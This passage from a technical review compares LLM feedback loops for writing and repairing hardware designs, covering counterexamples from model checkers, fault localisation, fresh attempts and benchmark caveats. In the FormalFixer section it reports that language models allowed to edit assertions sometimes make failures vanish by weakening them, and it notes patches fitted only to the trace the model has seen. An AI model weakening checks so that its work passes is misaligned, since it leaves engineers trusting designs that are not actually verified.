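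If the check fails, GPT-4.1 identifies the faulty lines and writes a patch, and GPT-5 takes over after five unsuccessful rounds. Two small programs prepare the feedback. For a syntax error, the *bug locator* extracts the lines around the error, because models often have trouble finding a line by its number. The *simplifier* reduces a counterexample to the function concerned and the signals that differ. Once a module passes, the modules above it can use it, so a later counterexample should concern only the new code.

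The researchers ran the system 20 times on each of 23 modules, with up to 20 rounds of repair per run. The table shows the eight modules that sometimes failed and, for comparison, five that did not:

| Module | Own lines | Correct at first attempt | Average rounds | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition (`f16_add`) | 46 | 65% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Adding magnitudes | 345 | 35% | 8.85 | 85% |
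| Subtracting magnitudes | 370 | 5% | 9.25 | 95% |
| 16-bit subtraction | 44 | 90% | 0.30 | 100% |
| 16-bit multiplication | 210 | 15% | 7.30 | 95% |
| Normalizing very small 16-bit numbers | 38 | 30% | 5.00 | 95% |
| 16-bit comparison | 62 | 50% | 3.15 | 95% |
| 16-bit rounding to an integer | 125 | 80% | 0.70 | 100% |
| HiFloat8 `normalize` | 68 | 15% | 6.40 | 95% |
| HiFloat8 addition | 257 | 70% | 0.45 | 100% |
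| The same over several clock steps | 421 | 20% | 16.00 | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplication | 147 | 95% | 0.05 | 100% |
| The same over several clock steps | 220 | 60% | 9.65 | 80% |

The other ten modules came out correct in every run and needed fewer than five rounds on average.

The 100 percent success rate for 16-bit addition assumes that the modules for adding and subtracting magnitudes are already correct. Those two modules do most of the computation, which is why the addition module has only 46 lines. The chance that both succeed is 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81 percent, so the complete adder cannot do better than that without restarting a failed part. Timing was the other difficulty, as spreading the HiFloat8 adder over several clock cycles lowered its success rate from 100 to 70 percent.

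Working module by module still made a large difference. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models the C program as plain text and had them write and repair the whole design at once. This never produced a correct 16-bit adder (about 1,130 lines) within the limit of 30 rounds. For the much smaller rounding unit, writing everything at once took fewer rounds than working module by module.

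The equivalence check does not cover size or speed. The generated HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37 percent more area than an engineer's version and was 85 percent slower.

To find out which parts of the feedback mattered, Li, Zhao and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the system 20 times on `normalize`. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Version | Success | Average rounds | Average in successful runs |
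|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 95% | 6.40 | 4.6 |
| Without the simplifier | 90% | 9.55 | 6.2 |
| Without the bug locator | 80% | 14.15 | 7.7 |
| Without counterexample guidance | 55% | 21.30 | 6.0 |

The average of 21.3 rounds exceeds the limit of 20 because each failed run counts as 40 rounds. Successful runs averaged 6.0 rounds without counterexamples and 4.6 with the complete system. Counterexamples therefore saved few rounds in runs that would have succeeded anyway. Their main effect was to increase the number of successful runs from 11 to 19.

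The other comparisons are weaker. The simplifier added one success in 20, which could easily be chance. The bug locator added three, but it handles only syntax errors, so much of the 20-round limit was probably spent making the code readable to the checker. All these figures come from one 68-line module and models released in 2025.

### Finding the fault from a failed assertion

In FormalRTL, the faulty module is always the one the model has just written, but in a finished processor the fault could be anywhere. *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (Das, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to BRISC-V, an open-source processor with the RISC-V instruction set. It used six modules of 171 to 381 lines that manage the processor's caches and bus. Each module had between 24 and 76 assertions, all of which the checker JasperGold had proved on the original code.

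A language model planted faults of ten types, such as a reversed condition or a wrong constant. One type did not apply to one of the modules, which left 59 cases. GPT-5.5 first received only the faulty code and a statement that the code contained a fault. If its patch did not work, it received the assertions that had failed, but never the traces.

GPT-5.5 repaired 28 of the 59 faults from the code alone and another 30 when also given the failed assertions. In one case, the fault was a change from `if (hit)` to `if (!hit)`. From the code alone, the model pointed to a different branch, which was correct. The failed assertion specified what must happen when the module is in a certain state, a certain message arrives and `hit` is true. These conditions identify one branch, where the model found the reversed test.

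The type of fault also mattered. The model corrected all six faults in which a register updated on the wrong clock edge, an error that looks odd in the code, without help from the assertions. It needed the assertions for all six faults involving a wrong constant, which can look reasonable.

The model also repaired modules that contained several faults. In the smallest module, it repaired every tested combination of two, three or four faults. In two larger modules with eight faults each, it repaired 15 of the 16 faults.

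The study has no control group for the second attempt. The researchers told GPT-5.5 both that its first answer was wrong and which assertions had failed, so some of the 30 repairs might have succeeded on a second try without those details. The code is also public, so the original may have been in the model's training data. The researchers accepted a repair when all the assertions passed, but these covered about 90 percent of the code's behaviour by JasperGold's measure, so an accepted repair could still be wrong in the part they didn't cover.

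A failed assertion is less informative when its cause lies many steps back. *FVDebug*, a system from NVIDIA by Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, builds a causal graph for such cases. Each node is an event, such as "`ready` is 0 at step 5", with arrows from the events that caused it. The system finds these causes with a JasperGold command that explains a signal's value, and traces them back up to 20 steps.

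A language model then examines every event together with the relevant code and specification. It has to give at least two reasons to suspect the event and two reasons not to, because a model that only looks for faults tends to flag normal behaviour. It develops at least three competing explanations from the most suspicious events and searches the graph for evidence. It then proposes patches from five different selections of this material.

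Bai and colleagues tested the system with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, on 38 faulty designs:

| Information given to the model | Fixed by the first patch | Fixed by one of five patches |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace, code and failed property | 23 | 25 |
| Trace sorted by time | 24 | 31 |
| Causal graph, full system | 27 | 33 |

The graph's advantage over the sorted trace is only two or three designs. The gap in explanation scores is larger, at 0.96 out of 1 with the graph and 0.47 with the sorted trace, but a language model assigned those scores. A patch counted as a fix if the assertion that had failed now passed. The researchers do not report rerunning the other assertions, so some patches may have broken something else.

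The graph makes large designs manageable. In two cases from NVIDIA chips, each with over 550,000 lines of code, the graph contained 189 and 80 events, and the analysis took about four and six minutes. The system correctly traced one failure to the verification code, which counted the data in the circuit but left out one of the paths by which data entered, and the other to a missing assumption about the inputs. The design was not at fault in either case, so a loop that could edit only the design would have tried to repair the wrong code.

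### Deciding what to repair

A failed assertion may mean that the design is wrong, that the assertion is wrong, or that the English specification leaves open something that both depend on. *FormalFixer* (Yu and Zhang, 2026) addresses this by treating the original specification as the only authority. A language model may add clarifications, such as which signal carries a pedestrian's request in a traffic-light controller, but it may not change the original text. If the code or an assertion contradicts the specification, the system marks it as suspect.

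The system then proceeds in a fixed order:

1. Before any check, the model compares each assertion with the clarified specification and corrects those that disagree. It also corrects obvious faults in the design.
2. JasperGold checks the result. For each failure, the system collects the signals that influence the failed assertion, with their values, up to 200 nodes and 20 steps.
3. The model examines the failed assertion first and repairs it if it does not match the specification.
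4. Only then does a separate call to the model look for a fault in the design. If the assertion alone was wrong, the design stays as it is.
5. The checks run again, for up to three rounds. If a patch prevents the checker from running, the system returns to the last version that worked.

The order matters because repairing a design to satisfy a wrong assertion makes the design wrong. But in steps 3 and 4, a language model still decides by reading an English text, and no proof supports its decision.

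Yu and Zhang took existing repair problems with a faulty design and added faults to the assertions, such as expecting a result one step too late. A case counted as solved only if both the design and the assertions ended up correct. With GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, and five attempts per case, the system solved 34 of 38 cases in a small collection and 84 percent of 875 in a large one. Without the clarifications, it solved 26 of the 38 cases and 70 percent of the 875. It also solved 26 of the 38 when it had the clarifications but repaired the design and the assertions in a single call to the model.

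Many of these repairs did not involve a counterexample. Of the 34 solved cases in the small collection, 22 were correct after the first step, and the rounds with counterexamples solved the other 12. In the large collection, the two stages solved about the same number of cases.

A system that may edit the assertions can also make a failure disappear by weakening them. Yu and Zhang looked for cases that passed every check but failed stricter validation. In the large collection, the rate was 5.4 percent with the clarifications and 12.3 percent without them. An engineer should therefore review every change to an assertion, even if the final check proves every assertion. In a loop like that of *Natural Synthesis*, the specification is fixed, so the model cannot remove a failure by weakening it.

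### How loops fail

A repair can break a requirement that the previous version satisfied. Tran suspected this had happened with the bus interface, and the detector that reports only once is a small example. If the next message mentions only the missing completions, the model may remove the `done` register and bring back the original fault. The loop can alternate between the two versions until it runs out of rounds. To prevent this, each message can list all the requirements and the earlier counterexamples, so that it covers both faults. Yu and Zhang also include the previous patches. When they inspected failed cases, they found that early, partial repairs had often left the design and the assertions inconsistent with each other, and that later rounds were used to reconcile them.

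In other loops, the model keeps returning the same wrong design. Tran reports that the runs that reached the limit of ten rounds were stuck, not close to a solution. A script can detect this by comparing each design with the earlier ones. The comparison needs an equivalence check, because a model can rename a register and reorder the lines, which changes the text but not the circuit. Hossain and colleagues instead watch for the same failure twice in a row, and then have the system revise its hypothesis about the cause. Their loop stops after two rounds without progress.

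Discarding the design and starting again may also help. In *When to Test, Repair, or Regenerate*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared repair with a fresh attempt on 56 designs that had failed their tests. A separate model had scored each design's likelihood of being correct. Repair succeeded for eight of the 32 designs with middling scores, and a fresh attempt for four. Among the 24 with low scores, repair succeeded for six and a fresh attempt for seven. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a design with a basic misconception is not worth repairing. Pan and colleagues try one repair and one fresh attempt whatever the score, then use the score to decide how to use a third attempt.

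A patch may also suit only the trace that the model has seen. In the counterexample for the detector that never clears its record, the output is wrongly high at a step where nobody signals. A model could respond by requiring at least one signal:

```verilog
assign allFinished = &next & (|finished);
```

This removes the violation from that trace, since the output is now low at step 1. But `seen` still holds 11, so if client 0 alone signals at step 1, the output goes high even though client 1 has not signalled again. A testbench that replayed only the old inputs would accept the patch. The model checker finds the new violation, so the repair takes one more round. If the model keeps adding exceptions, though, it can use up all its rounds without clearing `seen`. The model is less likely to write such a narrow patch if the message identifies the stale value in `seen` as the cause than if it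 shows only the wrong output.

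## Measuring whether feedback improves the designs

A company deciding whether to build a feedback loop needs to know how many extra proofs it gains by returning counterexamples to the language model. *Natural Synthesis* has the largest set of figures on this. Its scores rise with each round of feedback, but it does not include a test of second attempts without a counterexample, so some of the rise might have come from the extra attempts alone.

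### Scores after zero, one and two repairs

The main experiment in *Natural Synthesis* used all 1,586 specifications from the LTL track of the 2025 synthesis competition. The researchers first removed the specifications' names, comments and descriptions, which could have hinted at a solution. For each specification, the model wrote a design or, if it judged that no design could work, an environment. It then had up to two chances to repair its answer using a counterexample.

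| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 1,193 | 1,392 |
| Solved after up to one repair | 1,311 | 1,449 |
| Solved after up to two repairs | 1,355 | 1,467 |
| Failures at the first attempt | 393 | 194 |
| Recovered by the first repair | 118 (30%) | 57 (29%) |
| Recovered by the second repair | 44 of 275 (16%) | 18 of 137 (13%) |
| Recovered in total | 162 (41%) | 75 (39%) |

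Symbolic tools derive a circuit from the formula with an algorithm. In the competition, the best of them, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of these specifications, and the runner-up, SemML, solved 1,295. GPT-5.5 solved more than either tool without any feedback. Gemini solved more than the tools only after its first repair. Even after two repairs, it solved fewer than GPT-5.5 did on its first attempt, so the choice of model mattered more than the feedback.

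The recovery rates of 41 and 39 percent probably understate how often a counterexample led to a successful repair. The failures include designs for which the checker ran out of time and so returned no counterexample. *Natural Synthesis* doesn't report how many of the failures were timeouts. If a third of Gemini's were, for example, the model would have repaired 162 of the 262 designs with counterexamples, or 62 percent.

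GPT-5.5's lead over ltlsynt is less certain than it looks in the table. It depends on specifications that GPT-5.5 classified as unrealizable. At least 333 of these have no listed answer to confirm the result, and the published check may accept some invalid environments. The final lead is 170 specifications, so it would disappear if about half of those 333 results had wrongly passed the check. There is no sign of that many errors, and a simple comparison could reveal some if they exist. ltlsynt and GPT-5.5's first attempt both solved at least 1,103 of the same specifications, and any disagreement about whether one of them is realizable would expose a mistake.

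The computing resources also differed. ltlsynt had an hour and 160 GB of memory per specification, while the language models ran on their makers' hardware. The researchers ran the full benchmark only once per model, so they did not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

### More reasoning compared with another attempt

Both models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a setting controls how much. *Natural Synthesis* measured its effect on first attempts:

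| Model | Reasoning setting | Average reasoning tokens | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 1,082 | 630 |
| | Medium | 3,490 | 903 |
| | High | 14,841 | 1,193 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0 | 123 |
| | Low | 1,025 | 911 |
| | Medium | 3,450 | 1,287 |
| | High | 5,343 | 1,378 |
| | Highest | 6,892 | 1,392 |

With no reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 8 percent of the specifications. The paper describes the relation between tokens and solutions as log-linear, so each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of solutions. GPT-5.5's gains shrink faster than this at the top of the range, where 29 percent more tokens brought only 14 more solutions.

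A first attempt at all 1,586 specifications at the highest settings took about 11 million reasoning tokens with GPT-5.5 and 24 million with Gemini. The paper gives no token counts for the repairs, but if each repair used as many tokens as an average first attempt, one repair for each of GPT-5.5's 194 failures would take roughly 1.3 million. The first round of repairs brought 57 solutions, whereas moving GPT-5.5 from "high" to "highest" took about 2.5 million more tokens and brought those 14 solutions. Hard specifications probably take more tokens than average, but even at twice the average, the repairs would produce far more solutions per token than longer first attempts. However, a fresh attempt at each failed specification would use about as many tokens as a repair and might also have solved some of them.

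### Parameterized designs

For the 57 specifications with an open size, *Natural Synthesis* reports averages over three runs:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.7 | 35.7 |

Here, "solved" means only that a design passed at every size tried, which is a weaker meaning than in the main experiment. The main experiment's score is a lower bound on the number of correct designs, but this score is not a bound in either direction, because timeouts can still make it too low and designs that fail at untested sizes can make it too high.

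Feedback helped much less than in the main experiment. Gemini had 66 failures over its three runs and fixed ten of them, or 15 percent. GPT-5.5 had 64 failures, and its average didn't change. One possible reason is that many of these designs timed out at the larger sizes and so produced no counterexample. The paper doesn't break the failures down, so the failed designs may also have been harder to repair.

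The sample is too small to show much about either model, including whether feedback helps Gemini but not GPT-5.5. Gemini's ten recoveries could come from as few as four specifications, each counted in up to three runs. GPT-5.5's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5, about as large as the gap of 2.6 between the two models with feedback. If the 57 specifications were a random sample of such problems, a score of 36 would have a margin of error of about seven. The results do show that both models can often write a general design that passes at many sizes.

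The models did only slightly better when the size was fixed. At the largest competition size of each specification, Gemini solved 38.3 and GPT-5.5 solved 41.0, while ltlsynt and SemML solved 19 each.

### Why an earlier study found symbolic tools ahead

Two months before *Natural Synthesis*, Egolf and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using specifications from the same competition. Their experiment differed in almost every respect:

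| | Egolf and colleagues | *Natural Synthesis* |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 433, all labelled realizable | 1,586 of all kinds |
| Best language model | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Reasoning setting | Medium, at most 16,384 output tokens | Highest |
| Output format | SMV or AIGER | Verilog |
| Time limit | Ten minutes for the answer and the check together | Ten minutes for the check |
| Feedback | None | Up to two counterexamples |
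| Best language-model score | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |
| ltlsynt's score | 396 (91%), in ten minutes each | 1,297 (82%), in an hour each |

*Natural Synthesis* also lists the GPT-5 result in its table, as 229 out of 1,586. This makes GPT-5's success rate look like 14 percent, but it was 53 percent, because GPT-5 received only 433 of those specifications. The text next to the table mentions "substantial differences" between the studies, but a reader who looks only at the table would conclude that GPT-5.5 solved six times as many of the same problems. The paper also says that Egolf and colleagues had their models write gate-level circuits. That is true of their AIGER experiment, in which GPT-5 solved 150, but the 229 solutions were in SMV.

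*Natural Synthesis* attributes its different conclusion to including unrealizable specifications, using Verilog, providing counterexamples and allowing larger reasoning budgets. The counterexamples cannot be the main reason. Only 40 of GPT-5's 204 failures in SMV were designs with a proved violation. The rest were syntax errors, timeouts and 72 cases in which the model ran out of tokens. Even if feedback had repaired all 40 designs, GPT-5 would have reached 269 solutions, whereas the checker proved 354 of ltlsynt's designs correct. GPT-5.5 also beat ltlsynt's competition score before it received any counterexample.

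The reasoning budget does not explain the difference by itself either. At its medium setting, GPT-5.5 used an average of 3,450 reasoning tokens and solved 81 percent of the 1,586 specifications, while GPT-5 wrote an average of 8,930 output tokens, including its reasoning, for each SMV problem. The newer model and the switch to Verilog are more likely causes, but no experiment separates their effects. The format clearly matters, since GPT-5 solved about 50 percent more problems in SMV than in AIGER.

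The published totals are not enough to tell which approach is better on the realizable specifications alone. After two repairs, GPT-5.5 had failed on 119 of the 1,586 specifications. *Natural Synthesis* lists 458 of them as realizable, and GPT-5.5 solved between 74 percent of those, if they include all 119 failures, and 100 percent, if they include none. The 91 percent that ltlsynt solved in the other study falls within that range, so comparing the two would require results for each specification.

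Symbolic tools have also improved since the 2025 competition. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) reports that the new version of SemML is much faster than ltlsynt and the first SemML, and solves significantly more of the competition's specifications. The figure of 1,297 therefore no longer represents the best symbolic tool.

### Second attempts without a counterexample

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a new attempt can succeed by chance. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 specifications, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the last 20. It solves about 70 on its first attempt. If it retries the 30 failures without feedback, it solves about five more on the second attempt and two or three on the third, which is about a quarter of the failures. Such retries are especially useful with a model checker, which can identify a correct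 design when the model produces one.

Egolf and colleagues ran a loop of this kind with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, resending the same prompt for up to ten minutes. The model solved 50 specifications in SMV. At least half of these took nine or more attempts, and one took 135.

Pan and colleagues compared repairs and fresh attempts directly, on the 156 Verilog tasks of VerilogEval's second version. If the first design failed a test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could write up to three more:

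| After a failed test | Correct designs | Cost per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No further attempt | 75.2% | |
| Only fresh attempts | 79.2% | $1.09 |
| Only repairs | 80.6% | $1.34 |
| Both, in proportions that depend on a quality score | 82.3% | $1.23 |

Fresh attempts gained 4.0 percentage points and repairs gained 5.4, so about three quarters of the gain from repairing was available without feedback. The remaining 1.4 points correspond to about two tasks. The feedback came from tests that a language model had written, and such tests can be wrong, so a sound counterexample might have a larger effect.

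Chang and colleagues did use counterexamples from a formal tool. Their task was to write an English specification from existing RTL, and they ran six models three times each on two benchmarks. One version of the system told the model only that its specification had failed, and another added the compiler errors and counterexamples. Both allowed two retries. The averages over the six models were:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Retries after a bare verdict | Retries with full feedback |
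|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 81.4% | 83.3% | 85.5% |
| RTLLM | 75.7% | 77.8% | 78.2% |

Giving the model only the verdict produced about half of the gain from full feedback on VerilogEval and more than four fifths of it on RTLLM. Full feedback was best, or tied for best, in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Several of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

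In 2023, Cosler and colleagues trained a network to repair circuits without counterexamples. It received the specification and the faulty circuit, and the model checker only determined whether the circuit was correct. In one example, an arbiter for four clients had one wire controlling two of the grants. The network's first repair left two grants on the same wire but improved the counter that decides whose turn it is, and its second repair was correct. With repairs, the system solved 84 percent of the specifications held back from training, 6.8 percentage points more than the best earlier result. The network could handle at most five inputs and five outputs, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

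### When the failed attempt itself does harm

A repair prompt usually contains the failed design as well as the counterexample, and the failed design can mislead the model. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the two effects in a study of mathematical proofs. The proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or returns an error message. Two models had four attempts at each problem, and the prompt contained different parts of the feedback:

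| Contents of the prompt besides the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and an error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |

Qwen did much better with the correct error message than with the failed proof alone or with a wrong message, so the content of the message helped. But no form of feedback did better than simply asking for a proof. When the prompt included their own failed proof, the models often copied it, Qwen in 17 percent of its answers and DeepSeek-Prover in 61 percent.

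Li and Li also ran longer loops of up to 64 attempts on 11 problems per model. Qwen solved 44.5 percent when the prompt included its earlier proofs and error messages, compared with 62.8 percent when it started afresh each time. With only 11 problems, this difference could be due to chance. The histories also raised the average input per attempt from 115 tokens to 9,100. Repair did no better than starting afresh when the two methods had equal token budgets.

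Studies of small models that write software have found similar results. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did best when they started again without seeing their failed program, and real test results helped no more than a placebo. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), fresh attempts solved 25 tasks that retries with the failed code did not, and the retries solved seven that fresh attempts did not. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) found that repairs succeeded 4.3 percent of the time when the model was told which part of the code was suspect, compared with 1.1 percent with a placebo, but fresh attempts on nearly the same set of tasks succeeded 10.1 percent of the time.

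These results may not carry over to *Natural Synthesis*, whose models are far larger and reason at length, whereas Li and Li turned Qwen's reasoning off. Error messages also helped Qwen mostly on proofs written in an obsolete version of Lean's syntax, and a message about syntax is quite different from a run that violates a guarantee. The studies do show that revising with feedback can work worse than starting again, even when the feedback helps.

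### A fair test

An experiment could measure the value of counterexamples by starting from one set of violated designs and giving each design to four groups:

| Group | Does the model see its failed design? | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | No | None |
| Bare verdict | Yes | The design violates the specification |
| Full counterexample | Yes | The broken guarantee and the violating run |
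| Wrong counterexample | Yes | A guarantee and run of similar length from another design |

The first group shows how much retrying alone helps. Comparing the second and third groups shows what the counterexample adds. The fourth group tests whether the counterexample's content matters or whether any technical-looking message makes the model work more carefully.

All groups need the same number of attempts and the same limit on total tokens, including input tokens, because a failed design and a long trace can make a repair prompt much longer than the original prompt. The researchers should leave out designs whose checks timed out and report them separately. For parameterized designs, the final score should use sizes that were not used in the feedback loop.

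For such a test, one fresh attempt at each of Gemini's 393 failures would take only a quarter as many calls as the first round. If most of those failures were violations, the sample would also be large enough to detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. For example, if fresh attempts recovered 30 percent and counterexamples 41 percent, the difference would be about three standard errors. The same difference would be hard to distinguish from chance with only the 66 failures from the parameterized runs.

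Several existing studies contain part of this test:

| Study | Comparison it includes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Bare verdict and full counterexample, with equal retries | Fresh attempts, equal tokens, and the task of writing designs |
| Pan and colleagues | Fresh attempts and repairs, with the same limit on attempts | Counterexamples from a model checker |
| *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* | No feedback, bare verdict, broken requirements and counterexample | Hardware, and retries that vary |
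| Li and Li | Fresh attempts, correct messages and wrong messages, also with equal tokens | Hardware, and models that reason at length |

The study of software requirements found the largest benefit from counterexamples, but it used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time. Retries without feedback therefore had little chance of success and corrected only 12 percent of the wrong answers.

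Other hardware studies remove parts of a system and measure the loss. In the FormalRTL ablation by Li, Zhao and colleagues, counterexamples helped, but the test covered only one module. In *Veri-Sure* (2026), GPT-5.2 alone solved 76.6 percent of a set of Verilog problems, and adding a simple loop of simulator feedback raised this to 78.0 percent. The complete system, which also traces failures to small blocks of code and uses formal verification, solved 93.3 percent. Without formal verification, its success rate on hard problems fell from 85 to 73 percent. This is good evidence that formal verification helps, but the comparison does not show whether using the same computation for fresh attempts would have worked as well.

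### What each check proves about a repair

The measured benefit of feedback also depends on what counts as a successful repair. Hossain and colleagues recorded this for 629 repaired designs from three collections of faulty hardware. The table shows how many remained as they required one check after another:

| Check added | Repairs remaining | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 629 | The tools can read the design |
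| Testbench | 430 | The outputs are right for the inputs tried |
| Preservation | 430 | The tested cases that worked before still work |
| Unbounded equivalence | 140 | The outputs match the correct design for all inputs |
| Security scan | 140 | The scan finds no known weakness that the repair should have removed |
| Cost | 109 | Area, delay and power are at most about 20 percent above the reference |

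Hossain and colleagues point out that a testbench alone would report 3.9 times as many repairs as the full list of checks. The 199 designs excluded at the testbench came from a collection of security faults for which the system had no functional test. The 290 excluded at the equivalence check had passed only a bounded search, and the last 31 had no reference cost to compare with. None of these designs failed the check that excluded it, so the difference does not mean that three quarters of the repairs were wrong.

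The number of unbounded proofs mostly reflects the choice of benchmarks. The system reports an unbounded proof only if the circuit that compares the repair with the correct design has no registers. With registers, the best possible verdict is "no difference up to step k", however good the repair is. The 140 proved repairs therefore concern only five faults, all in logic without registers. In the other repairs, the search would have missed a fault as deep as the one Tran's 8-bit counter could have hidden. IC3 might have proved some of these repairs for runs of any length.

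A design that passes one check can fail another. All 199 repairs in the security collection passed the security scan, but nobody had tested whether the repaired designs still worked correctly. A module that blocks every access might pass such a scan. In the largest collection, 81 of the 399 repairs passed the functional checks but exceeded the cost limit.

Counting repairs can also exaggerate the evidence. The 399 repairs in that collection are for only 21 faults, because the system asked three models for up to five versions of each repair. Hossain and colleagues compared 408 pairs of repairs with identical area, delay and power, and found that every pair was equivalent. A study of feedback should therefore count repaired faults rather than versions of repairs.

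The same caution applies to the comparison of prompts with more and less information. Its 63 runs per prompt cover only 21 faults, and the system ran once for each combination of fault, model and prompt.

### Public benchmarks and newer models

The competition's specifications are public, so the models may have seen them in training, possibly with solutions. *Natural Synthesis* removed the titles and descriptions, but its printed example keeps signal names such as `finished` and `allFinished`, which a model could recognize. A proof is valid even if the model remembered the design, but if many designs came from memory, the scores would overstate how well the models handle new specifications.

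Some of the evidence suggests that the models were not simply recalling answers. A memorized answer should not require much reasoning, yet GPT-5.5 solved only 123 specifications with its reasoning turned off. ltlsynt writes its circuits in AIGER, so a model that had seen them would still have to translate them into Verilog. Gemini also solved more than half of the 57 problems from newly written English descriptions. The models could still have a subtler advantage, such as recognizing a standard arbiter and knowing how people usually build one.

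Changing the text of a problem without changing its meaning gives a more direct test of recall. Hossain and colleagues did this with ten designs that contained security faults. With GPT-5.5, their system produced repairs that passed the security scan for nine of the original designs, seven after they renamed the signals, and seven after they altered the code's structure. Exact recall therefore cannot explain most of the successes, but a drop of two out of ten is too small to show whether familiarity helped.

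Contamination is less of a problem for comparing feedback with fresh attempts, because both follow a design that the model got wrong. It could still favour one of them, for example if the counterexample led the model to reproduce a solution from its training data. The safest test would use specifications written after the models' training ended.

The models in *Natural Synthesis* date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. Pan and colleagues' results suggest how this affects the benefit of a loop. They ran their system, which combines repairs with fresh attempts, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol:

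| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, first attempt and final | GPT-5.6 Sol, first attempt and final |
|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, first version | 78.4% → 83.8% | 90.8% → 93.4% |
| VerilogEval, second version | 75.2% → 82.3% | 90.3% → 93.1% |
| RTLLM | 74.0% → 80.7% | 81.3% → 86.7% |

The stronger model gained fewer percentage points on every benchmark because it had fewer failures left to correct, but feedback corrected between 25 and 29 percent of first-attempt failures in all six cases. *Natural Synthesis* reports similarly close recovery rates, 41 and 39 percent, for two models whose first-attempt scores differed by 199 specifications. Feedback may therefore remain useful on the problems that a better model still gets wrong, although it corrects fewer designs in total. If most of the remaining failures are timeouts, better checkers will help more than further rounds of feedback.
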